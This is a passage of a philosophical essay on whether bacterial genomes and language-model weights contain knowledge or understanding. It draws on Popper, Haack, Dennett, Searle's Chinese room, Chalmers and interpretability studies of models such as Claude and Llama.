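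On this view, a gene's content is part description and part instruction. In *Biological Information*, Artiga (2024) gives the example of a gene for thick hair, which would mean that the environment is cold and that the animal should grow thick hair. The lactose genes and their switch would together mean something like "lactose is sometimes present here; when it is, make this enzyme". If a laboratory kept a strain for years without lactose, the description would be false, although the genes would still work perfectly.

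Stotz and Griffiths object that such content plays no causal role in an organism's development. If one bacterium inherits a working enzyme gene and another gets the same sequence through a chance mutation, only the inherited gene has the content, but both bacteria make the same enzyme. The same problem arose with the trained network and its identical chance copy. Shea can reply that the content explains why bacteria are well adapted to their surroundings, and that explaining how one bacterium grows is a different task. The reply seems fair, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a cell makes the enzyme because of its genes' content.

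It's also unclear what reads these messages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier *Biological Information* (2007) points out that ribosomes read sequences, but nothing in an embryo reads a message that describes a whole limb. Limbs develop reliably without central control. This is less of a problem for the lactose operon, where a few molecules carry out the whole process, than for a hummingbird's bill.

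Artiga considers it uncontroversial that genes carry information in the sense of correlation, but contested whether they carry any richer kind. Some philosophers, including Arnon Levy, treat the richer kind as a useful fiction. So "the genes specify this enzyme" is literally true, while "the genes know how to digest lactose" is at best true on one disputed theory. Even if that theory is right, it shows only that genes have content, not that they know anything.

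### Selfish genes

None of these arguments treats a gene as an agent. One could think that genes have content but no goals, as a shopping list does. Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976) described genes as if they had goals but made no serious claim about what they represent. Dawkins argued that selection favours genes that are good at getting copied, even at the expense of the organisms that carry them, and that we can often predict what will evolve by asking what would benefit a gene.

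The philosopher Mary Midgley attacked Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* in "Gene-Juggling" (1979). "Genes cannot be selfish or unselfish, any more than atoms can be jealous," she wrote. She thought that selfishness requires a self with motives, and that Dawkins kept switching between the technical and ordinary senses of the word, so that a theory about copying molecules seemed to reveal something about human nature.

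Dawkins (1981) replied in "In Defence of Selfish Genes" that he had defined "selfish" by a thing's effects. A thing is selfish if it promotes its own survival at the expense of others, whatever it feels or intends. A critic may dislike this definition, but she can't substitute her own and then call the theory nonsense.

This succeeds as a defence of the theory, but Midgley was right that Dawkins had slipped back into the ordinary meaning of "selfish". He had urged readers to teach generosity because "we are born selfish". That doesn't follow from genes being selfish in his technical sense, since a selfish gene can make an animal generous to its relatives. In the book's thirtieth-anniversary edition, he asked readers to mentally delete the "born selfish" sentence.

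The philosopher Samir Okasha asks in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) when biologists are justified in describing an evolved thing as if it were an agent. His main condition is unity of purpose, which means that the thing's traits evolved to serve a single overall goal. *E. coli* meets this condition well. The transporter, the enzyme and the repressor all contribute to the cell's growth, so it makes sense to say that the cell is "trying" to use its food efficiently.

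Male house mice that carry one copy of a stretch of chromosome called the *t* haplotype often pass it to more than 90% of their offspring, instead of the usual half, because it impairs sperm that lack it. Mice with two copies usually die before birth or, if male, are sterile. A biologist can predict most of this by asking what benefits the *t* haplotype, but not by asking only what benefits the mouse. Asking what benefits the gene adds little for the lactose genes, because their success depends on the whole cell's success. Both uses of the question are as-if attribution and imply nothing about what the gene knows.

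### Reasons without a reasoner

Making β-galactosidase when there is no lactose wastes energy and material, which is a good reason not to make it. Neither bacteria nor natural selection ever thought of this reason. Dennett called such reasons free-floating rationales. They explain why a trait exists, even though nobody had them in mind until a biologist worked them out.

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett distinguished two meanings of "why": "how come" and "what for". If we ask why planets are round, we are asking how come, and gravity is the whole answer. If we ask why the repressor lets go of the DNA when there is lactose, we can also be asking what this is for. Someone who thinks that reasons need a reasoner can restate the answer as a history in which economical bacteria outgrew wasteful ones. Dennett would accept that history, since he thought the reason consisted of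 nothing more.

He said such organisms have competence without comprehension. He compared Darwin's discovery with Alan Turing's. People who did calculations for a living used to need some understanding of arithmetic, but Turing showed how a machine that understood none could do the same work by following simple steps. Similarly, evolution can produce a skilled organism without a skilled designer, and the organism needn't understand its skill. Karl Popper and David Deutsch go further and count the skill itself as knowledge.

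Dennett thought comprehension came in degrees and was built up from competence, rather than being a separate ingredient that some creatures have and others lack. A bacterium that stopped making the enzyme when IPTG gave it no energy would understand slightly more about what the enzyme is for than a real bacterium does, but it would still understand nothing about how its own switch works.

### Genome and weights

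A genome and a neural network's weights both store the results of a long process of trial and correction, and both then shape another process without changing much themselves. They differ in several ways that matter for what we can say they know:

| | Genome of *E. coli* | Weights of a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| What set it | Selection among bacteria over a vast number of generations | Gradient descent on one network |
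| Capacity | 4.6 million base pairs at 2 bits each, or about 1.2 megabytes | For 70 billion weights at 16 bits each, 140 gigabytes |
| What it shapes | Which proteins the cell makes, and when | The activations, and through them the next token |
| Smallest meaningful unit | A triplet of bases, which specifies the same amino acid whatever its neighbours are | No obvious one, since what a single weight does depends on the others |
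| What reads it | Polymerases and ribosomes, which the genome itself specifies | Chips and software that people built |

The one sense in which genes uncontroversially code for something doesn't apply to weights, because no table converts a weight into a piece of the output the way one converts triplets into amino acids. A neural network is less like a genome than like Maynard Smith's evolved string, which set how much weight each rule got in a board game.

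The last row is the most interesting for self-understanding. Maynard Smith noted that the genetic code is unusual in coding for its own translating machinery. A bacterium's DNA specifies the ribosomes that translate its genes and the enzymes that copy and repair it. But DNA can specify a ribosome without representing how the ribosome works.

The bacterium's response to damaged DNA is its best candidate for a state about its own store. When the damage leaves single strands exposed, a protein called RecA collects on them and causes another repressor, LexA, to cut itself in two. This turns on about 40 genes, many of which help with repair. If the lactose switch represents lactose, this one represents damage to the bacterium's own DNA, and it could presumably be triggered in error in a similar way. Even so, it would represent only that the DNA is damaged, not what the DNA does or how the cell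 uses it.

A language model has nothing like RecA. During a forward pass the weights multiply the activations, but the network never receives the weights as input, so it can't inspect them as repair enzymes inspect DNA. Any information it has about them must come from their effects on its activations or from its training. Its training text includes textbooks and research papers about neural networks, so the weights may store a good deal about how weights work, whereas no bacterium's genome stores comparable information about how genomes work. But this information is about networks in general, and the model could recite all of it correctly while being wrong about how it had just added 36 and 59.

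## Whether there can be knowledge without a knower

A textbook about neural networks contains knowledge, in one ordinary sense of the word, but it doesn't know anything. The philosopher Karl Popper thought this sense of "knowledge" was the one that matters for science. In his 1967 lecture *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, he argued that such knowledge needs no knower. If he was right, a bacterium's genome or a network's weights could hold knowledge even if nothing in the bacterium or the network knows anything.

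### Popper's three worlds

Popper divided what exists into three "worlds". World 1 contains physical objects, world 2 states of mind, and world 3 the contents of thought, such as theories, problems and arguments. His lecture *Three Worlds* (1978) gives the example of *Hamlet*. Each printed copy belongs to world 1, the audience's experience belongs to world 2, and the play that the copies and performances share belongs to world 3.

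Popper assigned subjective knowledge to world 2 and objective knowledge to world 3. He took subjective knowledge to consist of dispositions to act, some inborn and some learned. An examiner means objective knowledge when she certifies that a thesis contributes to knowledge. Popper counted even false theories as objective knowledge, so he used the word "knowledge" more loosely than most philosophers do.

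He supported this with two thought experiments. In the first, a catastrophe destroys all our machines and tools, along with everything we have learned about how to use them. The libraries survive, and so does our ability to learn from books. Popper thought that civilisation would recover after much suffering. In the second, the catastrophe destroys the libraries too, and recovery takes many thousands of years. We can set out his argument like this:

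1. Civilisation would recover much faster with the libraries than without them.
2. The content of the books makes the difference, not the paper or anyone's state of mind.
3. Anything that makes such a difference is real.
4. The content is knowledge.
5. So there can be knowledge that nobody has.

The libraries would surely help the survivors, but only because Popper lets them keep their ability to learn from books. If a third catastrophe left the books intact but destroyed that ability, the books would be of little use.

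He also seems right that the books' content makes the difference. Books of random letters would be useless, while good translations would help about as much as the originals. The survivors start out knowing none of that content, so the difference can't come from what they already know.

In *Three Worlds*, Popper argued that the content is real. He proposed that anything is real if it can affect physical things, even indirectly, and pointed out that scientific theories have changed the world far more than screwdrivers have. A materialist can reply that ink and brains caused all these changes. But someone who described only the ink would miss what the English and Chinese editions of a book have in common, much as Dennett's Martians miss what different ways of ordering shares have in common.

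Calling the content "knowledge" is the most doubtful step. A critic could say that the books hold only information, and that knowledge reappears when someone reads them. Popper answered by comparing books to nests and webs, which biologists can study apart from the animals that make them. An unread book is still a book, just as a wasps' nest is still a nest after the wasps have left, but it doesn't inform anyone while it is unread, and the empty nest doesn't shelter any wasps.

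Popper's better example was a computer that prints tables of logarithms to 50 decimal places. The tables are kept in libraries, and nobody ever looks at many of the figures. Popper held that each figure contains objective knowledge, although no person has ever thought of it. He conceded only that somebody must be able to decipher the tables in principle, perhaps visitors from space after we are extinct. This condition needs some limit on how complicated the deciphering can be, or the visitors could also "decipher" logarithms from a rock, as in Putnam's argument. Popper added that it was "of no interest" whether he was entitled to call the figures knowledge, so a critic can refuse to call them that and still accept everything else he said about the tables.

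### Information that keeps itself in existence

The physicist David Deutsch adopted Popper's idea of knowledge without a knower but defined knowledge by its effects. In *Constructor Theory* (2012), knowledge is information that, once it exists physically in a suitable environment, tends to cause itself to keep existing there. Deutsch illustrates this with the ship of Theseus, which the Athenians preserved by replacing each plank as it rotted. The plan of the ship, and the ideas that led each generation to follow it, lasted after all the original planks and Athenians were gone.

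Genes hold knowledge by Deutsch's definition. Bacteria with working genes for digesting lactose grow well where lactose is the main food, and they copy those genes whenever they divide. A mutation that breaks one of these genes tends to die out there. The definition therefore distinguishes a working gene from a scrambled one, which the measure of causal specificity in the previous section could not do.

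Deutsch's definition measures how well information lasts, and truth is only one of the things that help it last. A chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who doesn't copy it can last for years among superstitious people, so it could count as knowledge there even though its only claim is false. Deutsch expects knowledge to survive criticism and testing, which would exclude the letter wherever people check such claims. Popper's unread tables don't seem to qualify either, because they don't cause anyone to copy them. A popular language model's weights do qualify, since people keep and copy models they find useful, which might be because the models are accurate or because they are charming.

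### Haack's reply

Susan Haack's *Epistemology with a Knowing Subject* (1979) argues that Popper's own views require a knower. Popper was a fallibilist, who thought we could be wrong about anything. Haack concluded that fallibilism is about people's liability to make mistakes, not about whether statements might be false, because "36 + 59 = 95" could not have been false, yet people can still get the sum wrong. A fallibilist theory of knowledge therefore has to include people.

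This shows that something must be able to go wrong, but not that it must be a knower, since the computer that prints the logarithms can also make mistakes.

Her objection about scientific method is harder to answer. Migotti (2018), in *From Fallibilism to Foundherentism*, explains that Popper had two requirements for science. An observation must be able to contradict the theory, and scientists must test the theory severely and give it up if it fails, instead of patching it. A theory can meet the first requirement even while its supporters treat it as dogma, but only people can meet the second. Zuzana Parusniková similarly argues in *The Devaluation of the Subject in Popper's Theory of World 3* (2016) that Popper undermined the critical activity that makes knowledge grow.

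Popper did have an account of how knowledge grows that applies to things that can't criticise. Growth starts with a problem, proceeds through a tentative solution and the elimination of errors, and ends with new problems. Plants and animals go through the same cycle, with natural selection eliminating the errors, and he thought that an eye contains something like a theory about what will be worth seeing. But he also said that an amoeba dies with its mistaken theory, whereas scientists can let their theories die in their place. That requires someone to consider a theory and reject it, so his account of what is special about science relies on the knowing subject he wanted to leave out.

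Haack (2019, written in 1980) also says in *Personal or Impersonal Knowledge?* that world 3 can't be both a human creation and independent of us. Popper has a good answer to this. People invented the whole numbers, but then had to discover which ones are prime. Similarly, people made up the rules of chess without deciding whether White can force a win.

### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *how* to do something from knowing *that* something is so. He argued that skill can't always come from consulting facts first. We can consult facts well or badly, so if skill always came from consulting facts, we would first need to consult other facts about how to do that, and so on forever.

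Haack discusses a cyclist who stays upright without knowing the mechanical principles involved. The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi concluded from such cases that nobody can make scientific judgement fully explicit. Haack replies that this doesn't follow, because someone else may be able to state the principles the cyclist can't. The network that added 36 and 59 is like the cyclist, and the researchers who traced its method stated the principles behind it.

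Genes are better candidates for knowing how to do something than for knowing that something is so, which would require true content. But a gene alone in a test tube doesn't digest lactose, and a file of weights on a disk doesn't add. Both are more like a recipe, which doesn't know how to bake. If anything knows how to do these things, it is the living cell or the running network.

Ryle thought intelligence required more than reliable performance. A good clock keeps time and a trained seal performs its tricks perfectly, but he didn't think either was intelligent. He thought that skilled people are also ready to notice and correct their mistakes. A bacterium fails this test when it keeps making an enzyme in response to IPTG, which the enzyme can't digest. A running language model does better, since it can often use the error message to fix the fault when a program it wrote crashes.

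### Libraries and librarians

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written but have no ideas of their own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend this view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* and then raise a problem for it.

A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare is also about Shakespeare, even if nobody meant to copy it. But language models write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald explain how these sentences could also get their meaning from people by imagining a program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it has meaning because the program took its words and structure from meaningful text. They argue that language models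 do something similar on a larger scale, producing intelligible text because people trained them on intelligible text.

Names that a model makes up are a harder case. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and state facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", apparently Robespierre, who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was later executed. Presumably nobody had ever called him that before, so the name can't have got its reference from the training text.

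Perhaps it got its reference from someone's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people:

- **The people who rated the model's answers in training.** Models without this training could probably do the task too.
- **The developers.** Two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and one to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred to anyone.
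- **The user.** A random text generator might have produced the same prompt by chance.
- **The readers.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising answer, but readers can also find meaning in marks that the wind has made in sand.

It would be simpler to say that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. If Dennett is right that a thing has beliefs and intentions whenever they explain its behaviour well, this is evidence that the model has them, and so is more like a person who knows things than a store of information.

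The made-up name is fairly weak evidence by itself. A short program could choose an encyclopaedia entry, invent a name and substitute it throughout. The new name would refer to the person in the entry, but nobody would credit the program with intentions. The model would provide stronger evidence if it could also discuss what Marion Starlight would have thought of Napoleon. The two comparisons may also fit different things, with the weights being like a library and the character in the conversation like a librarian.

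### Does Llama 3 know that platypuses are mammals?

Researchers often use an undemanding definition of knowledge. In *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), for example, a model has a piece of knowledge if it answers the corresponding question correctly, so a lucky guess would count. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five definitions from philosophy and illustrates them with a small model, Llama 3 8B. The model generated the claims that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur. It also generated the claims that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals.

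| To know something is to... | Does Llama 3 know that platypuses are mammals? |
|---|---|
| Believe it, when it is true, along with everything that follows from it and nothing that conflicts with it | No, because of what it said about eggs |
| Believe it, when it is true, with a justification | Yes, because it gave a correct explanation when asked |
| Believe it, when it is true, because one was aiming at the truth | Nobody has an established test |
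| Believe it, where the belief leads mostly to correct predictions about relevant matters | Yes, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always right |
| Be in a basic state that has no definition in simpler terms | There is no useful test, since the simplest version counts whatever the model says |

Fierro and colleagues' test for justification is too easy to pass, because it requires the steps of the explanation to be correct but not to be the reason for the model's belief. The explanation about carrying the 1 would pass, since it is a good argument that 36 + 59 is 95. As Haack points out, having good reasons for a belief requires that the reasons are good and that they led to the belief or sustain it. The network's real method is also a good way to add, so it may still know the answer, but its explanation is not evidence that it does.

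Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Only 11% of the philosophers said the language models of the time knew things, compared with 34% of the computer scientists. More said such models could know things in theory: 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists. Both groups liked the definition that requires aiming at the truth, which is the hardest one to test.

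### If nobody knows

Even if a language model is like a library, containing knowledge but knowing nothing, people could still learn from it, as Popper's survivors learn from their books. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that we could also criticise what it writes. A chatbot's claim that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday is unjustified if the chatbot has no access to tracking data, whether or not it believes anything.

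A library can hold one book that proves a theorem and another that claims to refute it. For anyone to be justified in believing the theorem, someone has to weigh the arguments and decide which is right. A network's weights are similar, because pretraining adjusts them to predict both histories of the moon landings and web pages that call the landings a hoax, and the model gives an answer only when it is run.

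Responsibility for mistakes also needs someone to bear it. If a misprint in a table of logarithms sends a ship onto the rocks, we might blame the printer or the navigator, but not the table. Haack accepted that she relied on other people for most of what she knew, including that whales are mammals, but she thought she was still responsible for deciding whom to trust. If a model knows nothing, its users and developers bear all the responsibility for its errors.

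Popper thought scientists should avoid believing their theories, so that they could give them up more easily. Haack replied that scientists will believe their theories anyway, and that the best safeguard is for different scientists to believe different theories and look for the faults in one another's. Both views require someone to change their mind. If a user reminded Llama 3 that platypuses are egg-laying mammals, it might well withdraw its claim that mammals don't lay eggs. But its weights would stay the same, and it would probably make the same claim in its next conversation.

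## Whether understanding requires a subject

Popper held that a library can contain knowledge that nobody has, but even someone who agrees would hesitate to say that the library understands the proofs on its shelves. Understanding, much more than knowledge, seems to be something a person does. If it always requires a subject, meaning someone who understands, then a network could store a great deal of knowledge without understanding anything, including itself.

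### What understanding adds to knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), we can know a fact in isolation, but to understand something we have to grasp how it is connected with other things. A child who is told that her house burned down because of faulty wiring knows why it burned down. But if she has no idea how wiring could start a fire, she doesn't understand why it did, whereas an electrician told the same thing does.

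The philosopher Alison Hills described this grasp as a set of abilities in "Understanding Why" (2016). On her account, someone who understands why the house burned down believes that faulty wiring caused the fire and can also:

- follow another person's explanation of the fire
- explain it in her own words
- conclude from the faulty wiring that a fire was likely
- draw the right conclusion about a similar case, such as a frayed cable under a carpet
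- pick out the wiring as the cause once she hears about the fire
- find the cause of a similar fire

Hills's list of six abilities doesn't include the feeling of understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets off the ground, or how pedals move a bicycle, when they don't. The list doesn't include consciousness either, and a good language model can do all six things for house fires. So anyone who thinks the model understands nothing about fires must deny that it has the belief or find something Hills left out.

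In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget (2015) argues that abilities like these leave out consciousness. He relies on cases in which a person's beliefs stay the same but her grasp of them improves. In one, Jane has smoked for fifteen years and is fully informed about the dangers, but she grasps them and quits only when a colleague gets lung cancer. In another, most people can learn that the Sun has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth, but they grasp it better once they picture a basketball next to an apple seed.

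Bourget argues that grasping a fact is different from being able to draw the right inferences from it. Every proposition has infinitely many consequences and a person can infer only finitely many, so if grasp were the proportion of consequences a person could infer, nobody would grasp anything. Someone who knows that the Sun's volume is 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres can infer that it is bigger than a house, that it would make a bad tennis ball, and so on, without really grasping how big it is. Someone who looks at a rectangular page grasps its shape perfectly, even if he can't work out that two identical triangles would make the same shape.

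Bourget concludes that to grasp something at a particular moment is to have a conscious experience with that content. He doesn't mean the feeling of "aha!", which can accompany a mistake.

Bourget accepts that we barely grasp numbers like 1.412 × 10¹⁸, because we can't experience them, and that we instead follow rules for symbols that "allow us to emulate thinkers that grasp these facts". But an astronomer who works with these symbols understands the Sun far better than a child who has seen the basketball and the apple seed. So even if grasping in Bourget's sense requires consciousness, a good deal of scientific understanding seems to require very little such grasping.

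### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running the right program is not enough to make a computer understand anything. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although that isn't in the story.

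Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the characters the rules specify and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them. A computer running the same program does only what he does, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand them either.

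The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* also covers his "derivation from axioms", which runs roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal, because they identify symbols only by their shapes.
2. Minds have contents, because thoughts are about things.
3. Manipulating symbols by their shapes is not enough to give them content.
4. So running a program is not enough to have a mind.

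Searle's Chinese room supports the claim that the shapes of symbols aren't enough for understanding, since Searle has all the rules and still doesn't know what the symbols mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that his target was functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of. He thought that brains are machines and that another machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, though he didn't say which powers matter.

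In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers parodied Searle's argument that a program isn't enough for a mind because it is purely formal. Recipes are purely formal, cakes are crumbly, and form isn't enough for crumbliness, so by the same reasoning following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. But people make crumbly cakes by following recipes. A running program is a physical process, even if the program on paper is only symbols, so we can't tell what it produces just from the fact that its instructions are formal.

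The most common response to the Chinese room argument is the systems reply, which holds that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

But part of a person can do things that the person can't. Your visual system works out how far away a ball is from small differences between the images in your two eyes, even if you couldn't do the geometry. So Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't prove that nothing inside him understands it. He added that the Chinese part of him would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", while the English part knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. His opponents deny this, and the thought experiment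 provides no independent way to check.

It's also hard to trust our intuitions about a process this large. A language model with 70 billion weights does about 140 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. At one operation per second, Searle would need more than 4,000 years for each token. He could fairly reply that speed has nothing to do with meaning. Still, the example relies on our feeling sure that there is no understanding anywhere in the room, and most of us picture a man with a book, which is a much smaller process than the one he would have to carry out.

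The robot reply is to put the computer inside a robot with cameras and arms, so that the symbol for "hamburger" has some connection to hamburgers. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from a camera, and some he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still understands no Chinese. He also pointed out, correctly, that anyone who makes the robot reply has conceded that manipulating symbols according to a program isn't enough by itself. But his answer again assumes that if the man inside doesn't understand, nothing does. On the teleological theories described earlier, a robot that learned from its own successes and failures could have states that are about hamburgers, whatever the man inside knew.

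### Three grades of understanding in language models

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that how a system works matters a great deal to whether it understands, whereas Searle thought the workings of the rulebook made no difference. The paper starts from the idea that understanding means grasping connections, and it looks for three kinds of connection inside networks.

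*Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways one thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activation in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, in pictures and in phrases like "the colored bridge in SF". It responds strongly only to that bridge, not to bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers fixed the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern therefore affects the model's output as well as responding to its input.

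A model has *state-of-the-world understanding* when it connects concepts in a way that matches the facts. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make every sport more likely, while the name makes basketball more likely and other sports less likely. For facts that change, Beckmann and Queloz rely on the network that learned to track an Othello board from lists of moves. Its makers withheld from its training all games that began with a particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games, and it still made legal moves when tested on them. Later researchers found that it records each piece as "mine" or "yours" rather than as black or white. Towards the end of a game, it seems to rely less on its record of the board and more on shortcuts.

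*Principled understanding* connects many facts through one rule. The best evidence comes from a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. For example, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

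Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and found that the network had learned to treat numbers as angles. It adds two numbers by turning through one angle and then the other, using a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers and w is 2πk/113, where k is how many times we go round the circle while counting to 113. The network gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct. On a slow circle the neighbouring answers score almost as well, so the network adds up the scores from five circles with different speeds. Two circles are enough to illustrate how this works:

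| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | Score when k = 1 | Score when k = 35 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.367 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.986 | 0.903 | 1.89 |
| 55 | −0.692 | 0.998 | 0.31 |

The slow circle barely distinguishes 13 from 14, and the fast one barely distinguishes 13 from 55, but only 13 scores high on both. Adding more circles increases the gap between its score and 16's.

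Beckmann and Queloz hold that this mechanism meets the main conditions philosophers have proposed for explanatory understanding. It relies on true geometry, brings 12,769 sums under one rule and works for sums that were not in the training data. But the network would fail most of Hills's tests. It can't explain anything or follow an explanation, and it can't attempt a similar problem, such as addition modulo 114, because it has no input for the number 113. A pocket calculator also applies a compact rule to sums it has never been given, and Searle would say that neither understands anything.

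Large models can do much more of what Hills requires, but Beckmann and Queloz doubt that they understand as people do, because shallow mechanisms operate alongside principled ones and sometimes override them. For example, models are less likely to accept a valid argument about apples, "vegetations" and institutions than an equally valid one about apples and fruit, because mechanisms that respond to the content outweigh the one that follows the logic. They compare a model's output to the verdict of a "gigantic committee" whose members vary enormously in expertise and mostly work alone. Such a committee can reach the right verdict even if no member understands why it is right.

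### The argument for a subject

Someone who thinks that this rules out understanding in a network could argue as follows:

1. To understand something is to grasp it.
2. Wherever there is grasping, someone is doing it.
3. In a neural network there is no one.
4. So a neural network understands nothing.

"Grasping" is a metaphor, and the argument depends on what it stands for. On Hills's account it stands for a set of abilities, and many things that aren't subjects have abilities. Bourget takes it to stand for a kind of experience, and every experience plausibly belongs to someone. The argument therefore works best on Bourget's account, but it is hardly needed there, because anyone who accepts that account and thinks networks aren't conscious can conclude, without mentioning subjects, that networks grasp nothing.

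The eighteenth-century physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg questioned whether thinking requires a thinker. Descartes had found that he could doubt almost everything except "I think". Lichtenberg replied in his notebooks that Descartes had claimed too much, and that we should say "it thinks", as we say "it's lightning". That "it" doesn't refer to anything. Similarly, perhaps we assume that grasping requires someone who grasps only because our verbs need subjects.

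In *Descartes* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that we can't say which thoughts can combine without referring to something that has them both. Suppose one thought is that the wiring was faulty and another is that faulty wiring overheats. If one occurs in Berlin and the other in Lima, nobody can put them together and conclude that the wiring overheated. The argument is especially strong for understanding, because understanding consists of connections.

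But Williams's point may require much less than a person. Language models contain a mechanism called attention, which copies information from one position in the text to another. If a user mentions faulty wiring in one message and an overheated socket in the next, attention can combine the two. It can't do this for messages in separate conversations. So something in a language model determines which pieces of information can combine, whether or not we call it a subject.

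Groups also give a reason to doubt this premise. John Hardwig's "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone. Suppose that together they could do everything on Hills's list for their result, but no single author could. If the group understands the result without being a subject, then understanding doesn't require one. If the group is a subject, it's hard to see why a network couldn't be one too.

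A defender of the premise can reply that each physicist understands only part of the result and trusts the others about the rest, so nobody understands the whole. This seems plausible, but it oddly implies that nobody understands some of the best-established results in physics. The defender might add that each physicist understands something, while no single unit in a network does, but no single brain cell understands anything either.

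A surgeon who opens a skull finds no one inside, yet the patient understands things. So the premise that there is no one in a neural network can rule out understanding only if it means that neither the network nor anything it sustains is a subject.

### What the subject could be

A sleeping mathematician still understands algebra because she could use it if she woke up, and a model's weights similarly retain its abilities while it isn't running. But it is hard to treat the weights as a single subject, because they can produce different characters, such as a doctor who explains vaccines correctly and a crank who gets them wrong. We would not say that one subject both understands and misunderstands vaccines.

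A forward pass yields only one token, so it can't explain in its own words why the house burned down. On Hills's account, it therefore doesn't understand why.

A conversation lasts longer, and of the candidates, it is closest to the virtual entity that Chalmers thinks people talk to. It can do everything on Hills's list, and it can combine information from different messages. In his *Selfridge Lecture*, Chalmers compares these entities to the characters in the television series *Severance*, who have separate memories for work and home. In the series, one brain supports two apparent people, much as one set of weights supports many conversations.

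Chalmers calls such an entity a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs", meaning roughly that we can interpret its behaviour in terms of beliefs, whether or not it really has any. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this account deals mainly with the mechanics of conversation and leaves out experience. The objection is fair if we want to know whether there is a subject of experience, but we can still use the mechanics to identify which entity we are asking about. The mechanics also raise puzzles. For example, a user can edit an earlier message to create a second branch of the same conversation, or paste the whole conversation into another company's model, which will continue it seamlessly.

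The remaining candidate is the assistant character. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats our dealings with chatbots as a kind of make-believe. On such a view, the assistant understands arithmetic only in the sense that Sherlock Holmes understands tobacco ash. *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Consciousness* similarly argues that if a model writes a story about Julius Caesar, nobody thinks the Caesar in the story is conscious, and that the serious candidate for consciousness is whatever produces the text.

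When the assistant correctly explains why a user's program keeps crashing, something real has found the explanation, even if the assistant is a fictional character. Conan Doyle could declare that Holmes understood tobacco ash, but he could not have made Holmes recite a correct proof of an unproved theorem unless someone or something had found one. The character may also affect how the model works, since in experiments described later, models detected their own internal states best when they spoke as the assistant.

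Of these candidates, the conversation best fits the way we normally talk about understanding, because it is the one that can explain, respond to an objection and apply an explanation to a new case. Whether it is a subject in any richer sense depends largely on whether such a subject must be conscious.

### Too short-lived to introspect?

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that not even a conversation has the unity that introspection requires. Introspection takes time, she argues, so one subject has to last from having a mental state to making a judgement about it. On the philosopher Derek Parfit's account, a person lasts through time if memories, beliefs and intentions link her earlier and later stages, and if these links have the right kind of cause. Following Jonathan Birch, Zakharova argues that language models have nothing like this. Each step of a conversation is a separate event,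 perhaps in a different data centre, and only a written record, which the model rereads each time, connects the steps. A man with amnesia who reads in his notes that he had a headache this morning isn't introspecting the headache. If Zakharova is right, models can't introspect, however accurate their statements about themselves are.

She acknowledges the possible reply that a subject might exist for a single forward pass and introspect during it. Later layers could represent what earlier layers had just done, although writing this down would take many more passes.

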